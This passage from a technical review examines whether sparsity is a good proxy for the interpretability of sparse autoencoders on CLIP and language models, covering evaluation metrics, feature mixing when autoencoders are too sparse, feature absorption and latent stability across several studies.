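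They name width as the other main influence, but its effect depends on which latents one looks at. At k = 20, the mean score of the Matryoshka SAEs rises from 0.16 with 768 latents to 0.23 with 3,072, then falls to 0.13 with 49,152. The zero fraction rises throughout, from 97.4% to 99.95%, so it doesn't track the mean score. The highest score reaches 1.00 in the widest SAE, but the lowest falls from 0.01 to −0.12. A wider SAE has more chances to produce extreme scores, especially if some latents are active on only a few images. For example, a latent active on only two nearly identical photographs scores close to 1.

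Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, found a more basic problem with the monosemanticity score. Its average was about the same for trained SAEs, an untrained SAE and random activations, both on photographs of birds and on everyday scenes. They acknowledge that Pach and colleagues designed the score for single latents, not whole SAEs, but the table above also compares averages over whole SAEs, so the same problem applies to it.

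### Matching latents to human annotations

Klotz and colleagues start from the concepts instead of the latents. They use two collections of photographs that people have annotated: CUB, which lists 312 attributes of birds, such as bill shape, and COCO, which labels 80 kinds of object in everyday scenes. They treat each latent as a yes-or-no detector that picks out every image on which its value is above zero. Precision, $P$, is the share of those images that have the attribute, and recall, $R$, is the share of images with the attribute that the latent picks out. The F1 score combines them:

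$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

The simplest version of the method matches each attribute to the latent with the highest F1. A second version allows for attributes that an SAE splits between latents, and builds a small group as follows:

1. Choose the latent that best matches the attribute, giving precision more weight than recall.
2. Set aside the images that this latent picks out.
3. Choose the latent that best matches the remaining images with the attribute.
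4. Repeat until another latent no longer improves the group's F1, or the group has three latents.

The group picks out an image if any of its latents is active. Suppose 40 of 100 bird images show striped bellies. One latent is active on 20 of these and no others, so its precision is 1, its recall is 0.5 and its F1 is 0.67. A second latent is active on 15 of the other striped birds and on 5 plain ones. Together, the two latents pick out 35 striped birds and 5 plain ones, raising F1 to 0.875.

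The final matching score is the average F1 over all attributes, minus the average for an untrained SAE of the same width. The subtraction corrects for chance matches, which are more common in wider SAEs. Unlike the concept count, this score falls only slightly when an SAE splits a concept. Latents that match no attribute don't affect the score, so an SAE can score well even if most of its latents are meaningless.

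A latent can match an attribute for the wrong reason. Klotz and colleagues matched one latent to "sports ball", but the four images that most activated it were all tennis scenes, including one with no visible ball. They therefore also test whether latents respond when only the attribute changes. An image-editing model produced 2,933 pairs of bird pictures that differ in one attribute, such as a solid or a spotted breast, and 2,534 pairs of scenes in which one picture lacks a kind of object that the other has. For each pair, they check whether the group matched to the added attribute switches on and the group matched to the removed attribute switches off:

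$$\text{TAPAScore}=\Delta_{\text{add}}-\Delta_{\text{rem}}.$$

Here $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is the average change in the first group, counting +1 if the latent switches on, −1 if it switches off and 0 if it stays the same. $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ is the same average for the second group. A perfect score is 2 for the birds and 1 for the scenes, where the editing only removes objects. If the tennis latent stays active after the ball disappears, that pair adds nothing to the score. Untrained SAEs and random activations score close to zero on this test, so the test passes the check that the monosemanticity score failed.

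Klotz and colleagues varied the sparsity of TopK SAEs of width 1,024 on CLIP, with k = 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128. On the bird attributes, the matching score was highest at k = 16 and 32 and fell sharply above that. On the scenes, it was stable up to k = 32 and then fell. The response to edited scenes was best at k = 32. The response to edited birds was best at small k, then declined, but partly recovered at the largest values. They recommend k = 16 or 32. Like the TopK concept counts on CLIP, these results suggest that sparsity helps up to a point.

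The best k may not simply be the number of concepts in an image. Klotz and colleagues chose k = 32 for their other experiments because the average bird in CUB has about 32 annotated attributes. But k = 32 was also best for the edited scenes, even though a COCO photograph usually has only a few labelled kinds of object. Scenes contain many things that the labels leave out, so the best k could still match the number of concepts.

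Increasing the width at k = 32 had mixed effects. For TopK SAEs on the birds, the matching score rose up to a width of 2,048, but the response to edits peaked early and then dropped sharply. On the scenes, the response to edits fell at the largest widths for three of the four designs, while the Matryoshka SAEs kept improving up to 2,048. The declines were milder for SAEs trained on DINOv2. As the width grows from 128 to 4,096 latents, the zero fraction of a TopK SAE rises from 75% to 99.2%. Anyone who chose a width by the zero fraction would pick the widest SAE, which in several of these comparisons responds worse to edits than a narrower one.

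### Concepts that need several latents

A low concept count can mean that an SAE has lost a concept, or that it represents the concept with several latents. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, measured how many latents it takes to represent a concept. They trained ReLU and TopK SAEs on vectors for photographs from ten ImageNet categories and for sentences from Yelp reviews. They labelled each sentence with its review's star rating.

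For each concept, Zhang and colleagues rank the latents by their individual F1 scores and select only the inputs on which all of the top $N$ latents are active. $N^*$ is the value of $N$, up to 20, that gives the highest F1. Requiring all $N$ to be active suits latents that are each too broad for the concept, whereas the group method of Klotz and colleagues requires only one, which suits latents that are each too narrow.

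A ReLU latent is active on one side of a flat boundary in the space of input vectors. A single boundary can separate a concept at the edge of the data, but a concept surrounded by others needs several. In artificial data, the best single ReLU latent for one surrounded concept has an F1 of 0.405, and seven latents together reach 0.887. A concept can also need several latents because the SAE hasn't learned the one boundary that would separate it. Tench, a kind of fish, is the easiest of the ten photograph categories to separate with a single boundary, but the best single ReLU latent for it has an F1 of 0.446 in one SAE, and five latents together reach 0.768. For one-star reviews, the easiest of the star ratings to separate, the gain is much smaller, from 0.541 to 0.590 with three latents.

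Among SAEs of the same width, the rank correlation between the number of active latents and N* averages between 0.76 and 0.82, so the best match for a concept tends to need more latents in denser SAEs. The range of sparsity is unusually wide, with k from 2 to 15,000 in the largest TopK SAEs.

This weakens the case for counting one latent per concept. Suppose a dense SAE represents tench with five latents that are each active on other things too. None of them might be close to the word "tench", so the concept may go uncounted even though the five together identify the fish fairly well. The count could therefore fall as SAEs get denser, even if they still represented all the same concepts. A low count would still be useful to a researcher who reads latents one at a time, but it would understate what the SAE represents.

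An SAE can have a low N* and still represent a concept badly. A latent that is active on a tenth of the tench photographs and on nothing else has an F1 of only 0.18. Requiring a second latent to be active as well cannot raise the F1, because it can only exclude more tench photographs, so N* can be 1.

Zhang and colleagues found that with ReLU SAEs, 13 of the 15 concepts scored best with several latents. But when they compared both designs, a single TopK latent had the best score for 12 of the 15. Counting single latents therefore probably misses more concepts in ReLU SAEs than in TopK SAEs. That could account for some of the correlation between sparsity and concept counts on CLIP, where the TopK SAEs have the highest counts and are also among the sparsest.

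In one of their experiments on artificial data, denser SAEs even did better. They took the latents that were active on every example of a concept and described the concept by the region where all of those latents were active. With about two active latents per input, 59% of the concepts in ReLU SAEs and 76% in TopK SAEs had the same region as another concept. With about 64 active latents, roughly three quarters of the concepts had a region that didn't fully contain any other concept. The data had only two dimensions and 12 overlapping clusters, so this result may not hold for real activations.

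### Descriptions written by language models

For SAEs trained on language models, the usual measure is automated interpretability scoring, which Korznikov and colleagues also used. One language model describes a latent, and a second uses the description to predict which new texts activate it. The latent's score is the share of correct predictions, and the SAE's score is the average score of a sample of latents.

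Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets*, used this kind of score on SAEs of width 65,536 for Gemma-2-2B. They trained a TopK SAE and a BatchTopK SAE at both k = 32 and k = 128. In both designs, the SAE with k = 128 had the lower score. The fraction of latents that are zero is 99.95% at k = 32 and 99.80% at k = 128, so this measure changes very little in a wide SAE.

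They also trained a single hierarchical SAE, whose loss averages the reconstruction errors for every limit on active latents from 1 to 128. This is close to the Matryoshka SAE of Zaigrajew and colleagues, which uses a few selected limits. The hierarchical SAE scored almost the same with 128 active latents as with 32. It also reconstructed the activations at least as well as SAEs trained for one limit.

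An SAE with more active latents isn't necessarily less interpretable. An ordinary TopK SAE with k = 128 only has to reconstruct well with all 128 latents, so it can spread a concept over many of them. The hierarchical SAE also has to reconstruct well with only its few strongest latents. A quarter of the terms in its loss are for reconstructions with at most 32 or fewer active latents, so the result is compatible with sparsity pressure during training making latents specialise. The result is harder to reconcile with using the number of active latents after training as a measure of interpretability.

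Balagansky and colleagues plot the scores but don't give the numbers, and they say that user studies are needed to confirm the result. SAEs with restricted learning score nearly as well as fully trained ones on this kind of test, so a small drop between k = 32 and k = 128 may or may not matter.

### Separating attributes by intervention

In *SAEBench*, a set of eight tests for SAEs on language models, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) explain that researchers optimised sparsity as a proxy because nobody knows the true features inside a model. The 2025 version covers seven SAE designs at three widths, from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, with roughly 20 to 640 active per token. The SAEs were trained on activations from Gemma-2-2B and the smaller Pythia-160M.

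One of the tests, RAVEL, measures whether an SAE keeps different facts about the same thing in separate latents. For example, it tries to make the language model treat Paris as a city in Japan while still treating French as the language people speak there. The procedure is:

1. Encode the tokens "Paris" and "Tokyo" with the SAE.
2. Train a mask that selects which latent values to copy from Tokyo to Paris.
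3. Decode the altered latents, put the result back into the language model, and let it complete sentences about Paris.
4. Average two scores, one for changing the intended fact and one for leaving the other facts alone.

Karvonen and colleagues find that RAVEL scores generally increase with the number of active latents. One would expect the opposite if sparser SAEs separated concepts better. A likely reason is that a very sparse code leaves out facts that contribute little to the activations. If no active latent for "Tokyo" encodes the country, there is no country information to copy. A denser code retains more facts and provides more active latents for the mask to select.

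RAVEL doesn't test whether a person could understand the latents that the mask selects, and the mask can select many of them. The finding is therefore good evidence that sparsity is a poor guide to how well an SAE separates facts for editing, but weaker evidence about whether single latents are easy to name.

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a large Matryoshka SAE with 50 to 150 active latents may do well on a range of tasks, and they don't recommend the densest SAEs overall. They argue that the best choice depends on the task, so they don't combine their test results into a single number.

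### Scoring latents without a label

A clear latent can fail automated scoring if its label is poor, and matching latents to words has the same weakness. *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) proposes leaving the label out. Under this proposal, a latent is interpretable if a person can tell the texts that activate it from the texts that don't, even if no one can describe the difference.

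In the main test, intruder detection, a judge sees five short texts and has to pick the one that doesn't activate the latent. Guessing gives an accuracy of 20%. The four activating texts come from the same tenth of the latent's range of activation strengths, so the test can score weak and strong activations separately.

The two researchers did the test themselves on 105 latents from SAEs with k = 32. Their average accuracy was 64%, or 78% on the strongest activations. A third of the latents scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. The researchers' scores had a rank correlation of 0.83 with those from the language model Claude Sonnet 3.5. That model dates from 2024, so newer models may well do better.

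Much of the objection to labels doesn't apply to this test. The CLIP latent for words that begin with h would have a fair chance of passing, because a judge could notice the pattern even if the vocabulary had no name for it. The test also needs no similarity cut-off, and synonyms don't affect the result. For SAEs on CLIP, a judge could look at five photographs instead of five texts.

But the test scores each latent separately, so ten copies of one latent would all pass. It is also fairly lenient towards latents that respond to two things. Suppose a latent responds equally often to snow and to handwriting, and the four activating examples are a random mix. With probability 1/8, all four show the same thing and the intruder is obvious. With probability 3/8 there are two of each, and the intruder is still the only one without a partner. In the remaining half of cases there are three of one and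 one of the other, so the judge has two odd ones out and has to guess. An ideal judge would be right 75% of the time:

$$\tfrac18\times 1+\tfrac38\times 1+\tfrac12\times\tfrac12=0.75.$$

An accuracy of 75% is above the human average of 64%, so a count based on this test would need a high pass mark to exclude such latents.

Paulo and Belrose also compared human intruder scores with other automatic measures. One needs no labels and takes less compute. It uses a small embedding model to check whether activating texts are closer to one another than to non-activating ones. The other two use labels. Fuzzing tests whether a highlighted word activates the latent, and detection tests whether anything in the text does.

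| Automatic measure | Needs a label? | Correlation with human intruder scores |
|---|---|---|
| Example embedding | No | 0.78 |
| Fuzzing | Yes | 0.77 |
| Intruder detection by a language model | No | 0.75 |
| Detection | Yes | 0.48 |

Fuzzing does as well as the label-free methods, so labels aren't necessarily the problem. Detection does much worse, and Balagansky and colleagues used it to compare k = 32 with k = 128. Their result is therefore weaker evidence about what people would find interpretable than a comparison using fuzzing or intruder detection would be.

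Paulo and Belrose don't compare SAEs of different sparsity, so we can't tell from their scores whether sparser SAEs would be more interpretable. They find that weak activations are harder to interpret, with accuracy up to 20% higher for the strongest activations than for the weakest. This is relevant to the TopK SAEs on CLIP, where lifting the limit of k active latents after training activates many latents that were too weak to be among the k largest. Any resulting loss of interpretability wouldn't affect the concept count, because the count uses only decoder directions.

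### Interpretability and usefulness

Researchers often want interpretable latents for steering, which means adding a latent's decoder direction to a model's activations so that the model writes about the corresponding concept. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs with higher automated interpretability scores are better for steering in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* They trained 90 SAEs of five designs on three language models. Each SAE had about 16,000 latents, with about 50 to 820 active per token depending on the SAE.

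The steering test used 100 latents from each SAE. A language model gave the resulting text three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so text rated 0 on any of them scores 0.

Wang and colleagues measure agreement with Kendall's τ. Without ties, this is the share of pairs in which the more interpretable SAE also steers better, minus the share in which it steers worse. Over all 90 SAEs, τ is 0.298, so the more interpretable SAE steers better in about 65% of pairs. The agreement is strongest among the sparsest SAEs:

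| Active latents | τ between interpretability and steering |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.54 |
| 80 | 0.35 |
| 160 | 0.18 |
| 320 | 0.18 |
| 520 | −0.22 |
| 820 | −0.05 |

Each row covers only 15 SAEs, and only the first value is further from zero than chance could easily explain. The six values average 0.17, below the overall figure of 0.298. Interpretability and steering must therefore agree more when SAEs of different sparsity are compared than when SAEs of the same sparsity are. This could happen if sparser SAEs tended to be easier to interpret and better for steering.

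Wang and colleagues then selected latents by how much amplifying them changed the model's confidence about the next token. This raised average steering scores from 0.13–0.17 to 0.29–0.40, still low on a scale that goes up to 2. The percentage improvement had almost no correlation with interpretability (τ = −0.07). They conclude that interpretability is at best irrelevant for the latents that steer most effectively.

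That conclusion goes too far because they compare an SAE's average interpretability with its percentage improvement, not the interpretability of the selected latents with how well those latents steer. An SAE that already steers well has less room for a large percentage improvement, so interpretability could be unrelated to the improvement and still predict the final steering score.

### Support, limits and contradictions

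| Bearing on sparsity as a proxy | Study | Active latents or k | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supports | Pach and colleagues | 1 to 50 | Mean monosemanticity score falls from 0.37 to 0.07 as k rises |
| Supports | Balagansky and colleagues, TopK and BatchTopK | 32 and 128 | Lower automated scores at 128 |
| Limits | Balagansky and colleagues, hierarchical SAE | 32 and 128 | Almost the same score at both |
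| Limits | Klotz and colleagues | 8 to 128 | Best overall results at 16 and 32 |
| Limits | Zhang and colleagues, photographs and reviews | 2 to 15,000 (TopK) | Concepts need more latents as SAEs get denser |
| Limits | Wang and colleagues | 50 to 820 | Interpretability predicts steering only weakly, and best in sparse SAEs |
| Contradicts | Karvonen and colleagues, RAVEL | 20 to 640 | Scores generally rise with more active latents |
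| Contradicts | Zhang and colleagues, artificial data | 2 to 64 | Joint descriptions become more precise as SAEs get denser |

The label-free scores of Paulo and Belrose belong in none of these groups until someone computes them at several levels of sparsity.

Both supporting results come from measures that score one latent at a time, whereas both contradicting results come from measures that combine many latents. The matching method of Klotz and colleagues allows up to three latents per concept, and it favours moderate sparsity. With so few studies, this pattern could be a coincidence, but it makes sense because narrow latents are easier to recognise individually, while tasks that can combine latents benefit from a code that leaves less out. Sparsity is therefore a more plausible guide for reading latents one by one than for editing a model's knowledge. Even for reading latents, the hierarchical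 SAE is a good reason to check a denser SAE's latents before rejecting it.

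## What goes wrong when an autoencoder is too sparse

The TopK concept counts on CLIP are highest at k = 64, not at the sparser k = 32, and Klotz and colleagues got their best matches to bird attributes at k = 16 and 32, not at k = 8. One possible reason is that an input can contain more concepts than the SAE has active latents. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) studied what an SAE learns in that situation. They started with artificial data because nobody knows how many concepts a real activation vector contains.

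### A toy model with known features

In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's toy model, each feature is a fixed direction at right angles to all the others. Each input vector is the sum of a random selection of features at random strengths, so the researchers know the true number of features active in an average input.

The main version has 50 features in 100 dimensions. The most common feature is present in 34.5% of inputs and the rarest in 5%, with the rest spaced evenly between them. Random correlations make some pairs of features occur together more often than chance and others less often. The true number of active features is 11. (The stated rates add up to only 9.9, so the step that adds the correlations presumably raises them.) Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK SAEs on this data with three limits:

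| Average active latents | What the SAE learns |
|---|---|
| 5 | Every latent mixes several features, and latents for common features are the worst affected |
| 11 | Each latent matches one feature |
| 18 | Many latents match one feature, but others are mixtures |

A smaller version with five features shows which features get mixed. Each feature is present in 40% of inputs, so the true average is 2 features per input. The first feature is positively correlated with each of the other four, which are uncorrelated with one another. An SAE with an average of 2 active latents learned all five features correctly. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started another SAE from this correct solution but allowed it an average of only 1.8 active latents, and training moved it away from that solution. The latents for the other four features each gained a component of the first feature. When the correlations were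 negative, they gained a negative component instead, and when there was no correlation, they gained none. In photographs, a latent for snow might gain a positive component of the direction for skis and a small negative component of the direction for beaches.

### Why mixing lowers the error

When an SAE is too sparse, mixed latents give a lower reconstruction loss than the true features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built an SAE from the true features of the 50-feature model and limited it to 5 active latents. Its mean squared error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained SAE with mixed latents under the same limit. A researcher who chose between the two by reconstruction at equal sparsity would reject the SAE built from the true features.

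Their two-feature example shows where the gain comes from. The first feature is "dog" and the second is "leash". The inputs are (1, 0) for a dog alone (40% of inputs), (1, 1) for a dog with a leash (40%) and (0, 0) for neither (20%). Only one latent can be active at a time. Its decoder direction has length 1, and its value is the projection of the input onto that direction.

A latent that points exactly along "dog" reconstructs a dog alone perfectly but leaves out the leash when there is one. A latent tilted towards "leash" could point along (0.6, 0.4), which is about (0.83, 0.55) when scaled to length 1. For a dog alone, this latent's value is 0.83 and the reconstruction is (0.69, 0.46), so the squared error is $0.31^2+0.46^2\approx0.31$. For a dog with a leash, its value is 1.39 and the reconstruction is (1.15, 0.77), which is much closer to (1, 1) than the first latent's reconstruction,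 (1, 0).

| Input | Share of inputs | Error of the "dog" latent | Error of the mixed latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog alone | 40% | 0 | 0.308 |
| Dog and leash | 40% | 1 | 0.077 |
| Neither | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.4 | 0.154 |

The mixed latent adds a bit of leash to every dog, and this costs less than omitting the leash from half of them.

Even a small tilt, with the latent pointing along (1, 0.1), lowers the average error from 0.4 to about 0.325. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove a version of this for any number of features. Suppose latent $i$ is active on some inputs where feature $j$ is present but has no active latent. Tilting latent $i$ towards feature $j$ by a small amount $\varepsilon$ reduces the error on those inputs in proportion to $\varepsilon$, and increases it on others only in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$. When $\varepsilon$ is small enough, the reduction outweighs the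 increase, so the correct solution isn't even a local minimum of the loss.

The proof doesn't explain the negative components, although Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that it does. It assumes an SAE without biases, in which the small tilt that helps is always towards the missing feature, even if the two features are negatively correlated. But the SAEs they trained had biases. A bias can supply the average amount of a missing feature, and each latent then corrects for whether the feature is more or less common than average when that latent is active. This would produce the signs in the experiment. An SAE with biases is also closer to the CLIP SAEs, which have a bias too.

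A latent can mix features and still pass the tests for a valid concept. Suppose the word vectors coincide with the features, and a latent contains seven unrelated features with a component of 0.3 each. Its component along its main feature is then

$$\sqrt{1-7\times0.3^2}\approx0.61,$$

which is above 0.42 and just over twice 0.3. The latent passes if no other latent is closer than 0.3 to the same word. Real matches on CLIP have less room, however. If an unmixed latent would have a similarity of 0.59 to "smile", the same amount of mixing could reduce it to 0.36, and the latent would fail. Mixing could therefore lower the concept count in very sparse SAEs, but the latents that still pass wouldn't necessarily be free of it.

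### Finding the right sparsity without knowing the features

If many latents contain some of the same feature, their decoder directions become more similar. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use this as a proxy for mixing. With $d$ latents and decoder directions $p_i$, they calculate the average absolute similarity over all pairs:

$$c_{\text{dec}}=\frac{2}{d(d-1)}\sum_{i<j}|\cos(p_i,p_j)|.$$

For example, if two latents each have a component of 0.3 along a shared feature and are otherwise at right angles, their similarity is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Random directions in a 768-dimensional space have an average absolute similarity of only about 0.029.

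In the 50-feature toy model, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest at 11 active latents, the correct number. It was still roughly lowest there when the 50 features shared 40 dimensions and so overlapped. For an SAE with only 25 latents, the minimum moved to about 7.6, the average number of active features among the 25 most common. The best sparsity therefore depends on both the SAE's width and the data, and narrower SAEs should have fewer active latents.

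To test a real model, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on layer 5 of Gemma-2-2b, using three random seeds at each sparsity level, and evaluated them on more than 100 sparse probing tasks. Below about 200 active latents per token, $c_{\text{dec}}$ rose sharply, and probing performance peaked at about the same point. They found the same pattern in Llama-3.2-1b. Most of the public SAEs they surveyed have fewer than 100 active latents per token, so on this evidence many are too sparse.

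The agreement between $c_{\text{dec}}$ and probing is encouraging because only probing uses labels. But on layer 5 of Gemma, the lowest value of $c_{\text{dec}}$ lies in a long, shallow stretch above an $L_0$ of 200, so the paper instead uses the point where the steep rise begins. It acknowledges that the proxy is better at ruling out SAEs that are far too sparse than at finding an exact optimum. Probes can also combine latents, so they may favour denser codes than a person reading latents one at a time would need.

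There may be no single right number of active latents. In layer 12 of Gemma, some of an SAE's latents seemed cleaner with 750 active than with 200, while others seemed more mixed. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that 750 is too few for some latents and too many for others. JumpReLU SAEs, which learn a separate activation threshold for each latent, did much better on probing at this end of the range.

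### From the toy model to CLIP

The figure of 200 for Gemma isn't a target for CLIP, because a Gemma vector represents one token at one layer, while a CLIP vector summarises a whole image. The two peaks on CLIP also differ. Klotz and colleagues used SAEs with 1,024 latents instead of 6,144 or more, so the toy model would predict a lower optimum. But they also used a different measure, and either difference could account for the gap.

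The toy model is also simpler than CLIP in important ways. Its features are at right angles and add up exactly, while CLIP's vector for a picture of two things is only roughly the sum of the vectors for each. The main toy experiments also use one latent per feature, so the SAE has no extra latents for combinations. In the dog and leash example, a second latent halfway between the two features would reduce the error to zero, because one latent could represent dogs without leashes and the other could represent dogs with leashes. An SAE with thousands of latents might learn many such combinations instead of tilting every latent a little. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso didn't train ordinary TopK SAEs, but they expect the results to apply to those too because BatchTopK is so similar.

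Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also started toy SAEs at the wrong sparsity and moved them gradually to the correct 11 active latents. An SAE that started at 20 active latents ended up with the correct features, but one that started at 2 still had many wrong latents after 5,000 training steps at the correct setting. This experiment is relevant to the CLIP results because Zaigrajew and colleagues lift the TopK limit after training.

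Lifting the limit after training can't repair the decoder directions, however many latents become active, because no further learning takes place. To judge whether an SAE is too sparse in the toy model's sense, researchers should therefore compare the number of concepts in an image with k, rather than with the number of latents active once the limit is lifted.

### Strongly active latents on CLIP

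Zaigrajew and colleagues don't test for mixing, but one of their results could be a sign of it. They looked at latents with activations above 15 and calculated what share of them were valid concepts:

| SAE | Valid share of latents active above 15 |
|---|---|
| TopK, k = 32 | 5% |
| TopK, k = 64 | 0% |
| TopK, k = 128 | 0% |
| TopK, k = 256 | 67% |
| Matryoshka (two SAEs) | 38% and 32% |

The three TopK SAEs with the highest concept counts have almost no valid concepts among their most strongly active latents. Mixing could produce this pattern, because a mixed latent reaches its highest values when several of its features occur together. In the example above, the mixed latent has a value of 0.83 for a dog alone and 1.39 for a dog with a leash. A latent that combines many common features would be very active and far from any single word.

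However, the groups contain only 3 to 113 latents. A group of three can only give 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, so the most extreme figures may rest on very few latents. The threshold of 15 may also select different kinds of latent in different SAEs. When an SAE builds the same vector from fewer latents, their values must be larger, so more of them may exceed 15 whatever they represent. Comparing the top 1% of latents in each SAE would avoid this. The result justifies inspecting these latents by hand, but it doesn't establish that they are mixtures.

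### Feature absorption

Feature absorption occurs when a latent for a general concept stays inactive on some examples because a latent for a more specific concept already covers them. For example, a latent for dogs might be active on every breed except dalmatians, because the dalmatian latent's decoder direction includes the direction for dogs. The SAE then needs one active latent to represent a dalmatian instead of two. Bussmann and colleagues describe the resulting general features as missing or warped.

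The two-latent solution for dogs and leashes is a small case of this. The first latent points exactly along "dog", and the second points halfway between "dog" and "leash". For a dog with a leash, the first latent's projection is 1 and the second's is 1.41, so only the second is active. The "dog" latent is therefore active on dogs without leashes and nothing else:

| Property of the "dog" latent | Value |
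|---|---|
| Similarity to the word "dog" | 1 |
| Precision | 100% |
| Recall | 50% |

The reconstruction is perfect, and the code is as sparse as it can be without losing information. The latent's name is also correct, but the latent does not activate on half the dogs.

The ratio test might catch this case, but not reliably. If it compares the two best latents for "dog", their similarities are 1 and 0.71, so "dog" fails. But if the leash contributes 2.5 times as much to the vector as the dog does, the second latent points along (1, 2.5) and its similarity to "dog" is only 0.37. Both "dog" and "leash" then pass, and the concept count is two.

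Lifting the limit of one active latent would make the "dog" latent active on all dogs again, but it would also make the second latent active on dogs without leashes, reducing that latent's precision for leashes to 50%. In this example, the limit determines which latent has the problem. In a trained SAE, lifting the limit might not restore the "dog" latent, because the encoder can learn to keep the general latent off whenever the specific feature is present.

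Absorption could explain a result from Zaigrajew and colleagues. When they compared SAEs on the word "face", only the Matryoshka SAEs had learned the concept, even though most of the TopK SAEs have more valid concepts overall. A face is a general concept that occurs with many specific ones, such as smiles and beards. An SAE could represent most faces through its latents for those specific concepts and never learn a separate latent for faces. This would barely lower the concept count, since "face" counts the same as any other word.

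A design that trains at several levels at once might protect general concepts. A summary of the paper by Bussmann and colleagues on the website of MATS, a research training programme, reports that their Matryoshka SAEs have less feature absorption but slightly worse reconstruction. In their design, specific latents outside the fixed inner set can't replace a general latent inside it. The CLIP version has no such set, and according to the argument in *Sparse but Wrong*, the loss terms that allow only a few latents should encourage mixing. Whether the terms that allow more latents offset this is an open question, and a single word that Zaigrajew and colleagues chose themselves is too little evidence to settle it.

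### Whether a latent stays active when the wording changes

A latent can also miss cases because its activation falls just short of the k largest. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (*Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, 2026) measured how often this happens in TopK SAEs on GPT-2, and their results favour sparser SAEs. They define a latent's sensitivity as the probability that it stays active when someone rewrites the text without changing its meaning.

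They trained SAEs with three widths (3,072, 6,144 and 12,288) and three values of k, with three random seeds for each of the nine combinations. The effect was mainly on rare latents, which they define as those active on 0.5% to 5% of inputs:

| k | Mean sensitivity of rare latents | Inputs with a very small gap at the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.645 | 10% |
| 64 | 0.591 | 27% |
| 128 | 0.497 | 54% |

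The last column counts inputs on which the k-th and (k+1)-th largest scores differ by less than 0.01. With a larger k, the cutoff falls where many scores are close together, so a small change in wording can reorder them. At width 12,288 and k = 128, latents closest to the cutoff dropped out 94% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those farthest from it. Reconstruction improved as k rose, so measuring it did not reveal the problem.

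Averaged over k, the sensitivity of rare latents was nearly the same at all three widths (0.575, 0.589 and 0.570). Huang and colleagues conclude that k causes the decline, not width, but the effect of k may depend on width. In a separate set of five runs, they report a sensitivity of 0.585 for width 12,288 with k = 128. If the three runs in the main experiment were similar, the SAEs of that width with k = 32 and 64 must have averaged about 0.56 to give an overall mean of 0.570. At the largest width, sensitivity would then not have fallen steadily as k increased, and most of the decline would come from the narrower SAEs.

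The comparison is also complicated because changing k changes which latents count as rare, meaning active on 0.5% to 5% of inputs. The average latent is active on at most k/width of the inputs, which at width 12,288 is 0.26% for k = 32 and 1.04% for k = 128.

Huang and colleagues then added a loss term that keeps a text's active latents ranked above their closest competitors when the wording changes. On 856 new texts, each with two rewritten versions, the added term raised the sensitivity of rare latents from 0.467 to 0.555 and left reconstruction almost unchanged. It also helped slightly on a Qwen model (0.929 to 0.946) but not on Gemma-2-9B (0.647 to 0.639). So some of the instability in GPT-2 can be avoided without changing k.

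These results are compatible with *Sparse but Wrong*, because a latent that mixes concepts can still have high sensitivity. If a latent responds to both dogs and leashes, it may stay active when a rewritten sentence makes one of them less prominent. Sensitivity measures whether a latent is consistently active, not whether it represents one concept. A stricter sparsity limit could therefore make latents both more consistently active and more mixed.

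A similar test for CLIP could use two photographs of the same scene, or two crops of one photograph. For the published SAEs, researchers would need to run the test both with and without the TopK limit. Without the limit, a latent becomes inactive only if its own value falls to zero or below, regardless of the other latents' values.

### Testing when a latent is active

The concept count depends only on decoder directions, so it doesn't show whether a latent is active on the wrong images or inactive on the right ones. Measuring each valid concept's precision and recall would reveal both errors. ImageNet is useful for this because its categories include over 100 dog breeds. If a latent named "dog" has high recall on most breeds but almost none on dalmatians, and another latent has high recall on dalmatians and a decoder direction partly aligned with that of "dog", absorption is the likely cause.

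For concepts without labels, people can estimate a latent's precision by looking at a random sample of the images that activate it, whether weakly or strongly.

Recall takes more work to measure because missed cases are rare. If 1% of images show a concept and the latent is active on half of those, about 0.5% of the images on which it is inactive show the concept, so a random sample of 200 such images would contain about one missed case. Searching captions for the concept's name and its synonyms would find candidates much faster, although captions omit many visible things.

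Researchers also need to check whether the number of valid concepts peaks, because a correlation can hide a peak. Among the narrowest TopK SAEs, for instance, the rank correlation between a smaller k and a higher count is 0.8, even though the count falls when k drops from 64 to 32.

Calculating $c_{\text{dec}}$ for SAEs on both sides of the peak would help explain the decline. If mixing is the cause, decoder directions should become more similar as the count falls, and precision or recall should get worse. If neither happens, the ratio test or the vocabulary is a more likely explanation.

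The calculation should leave out dead latents. In the widest TopK SAE with k = 32, about 83% of all pairs include at least one dead latent, so the average over all pairs would be a poor measure of the latents the SAE learned to use.
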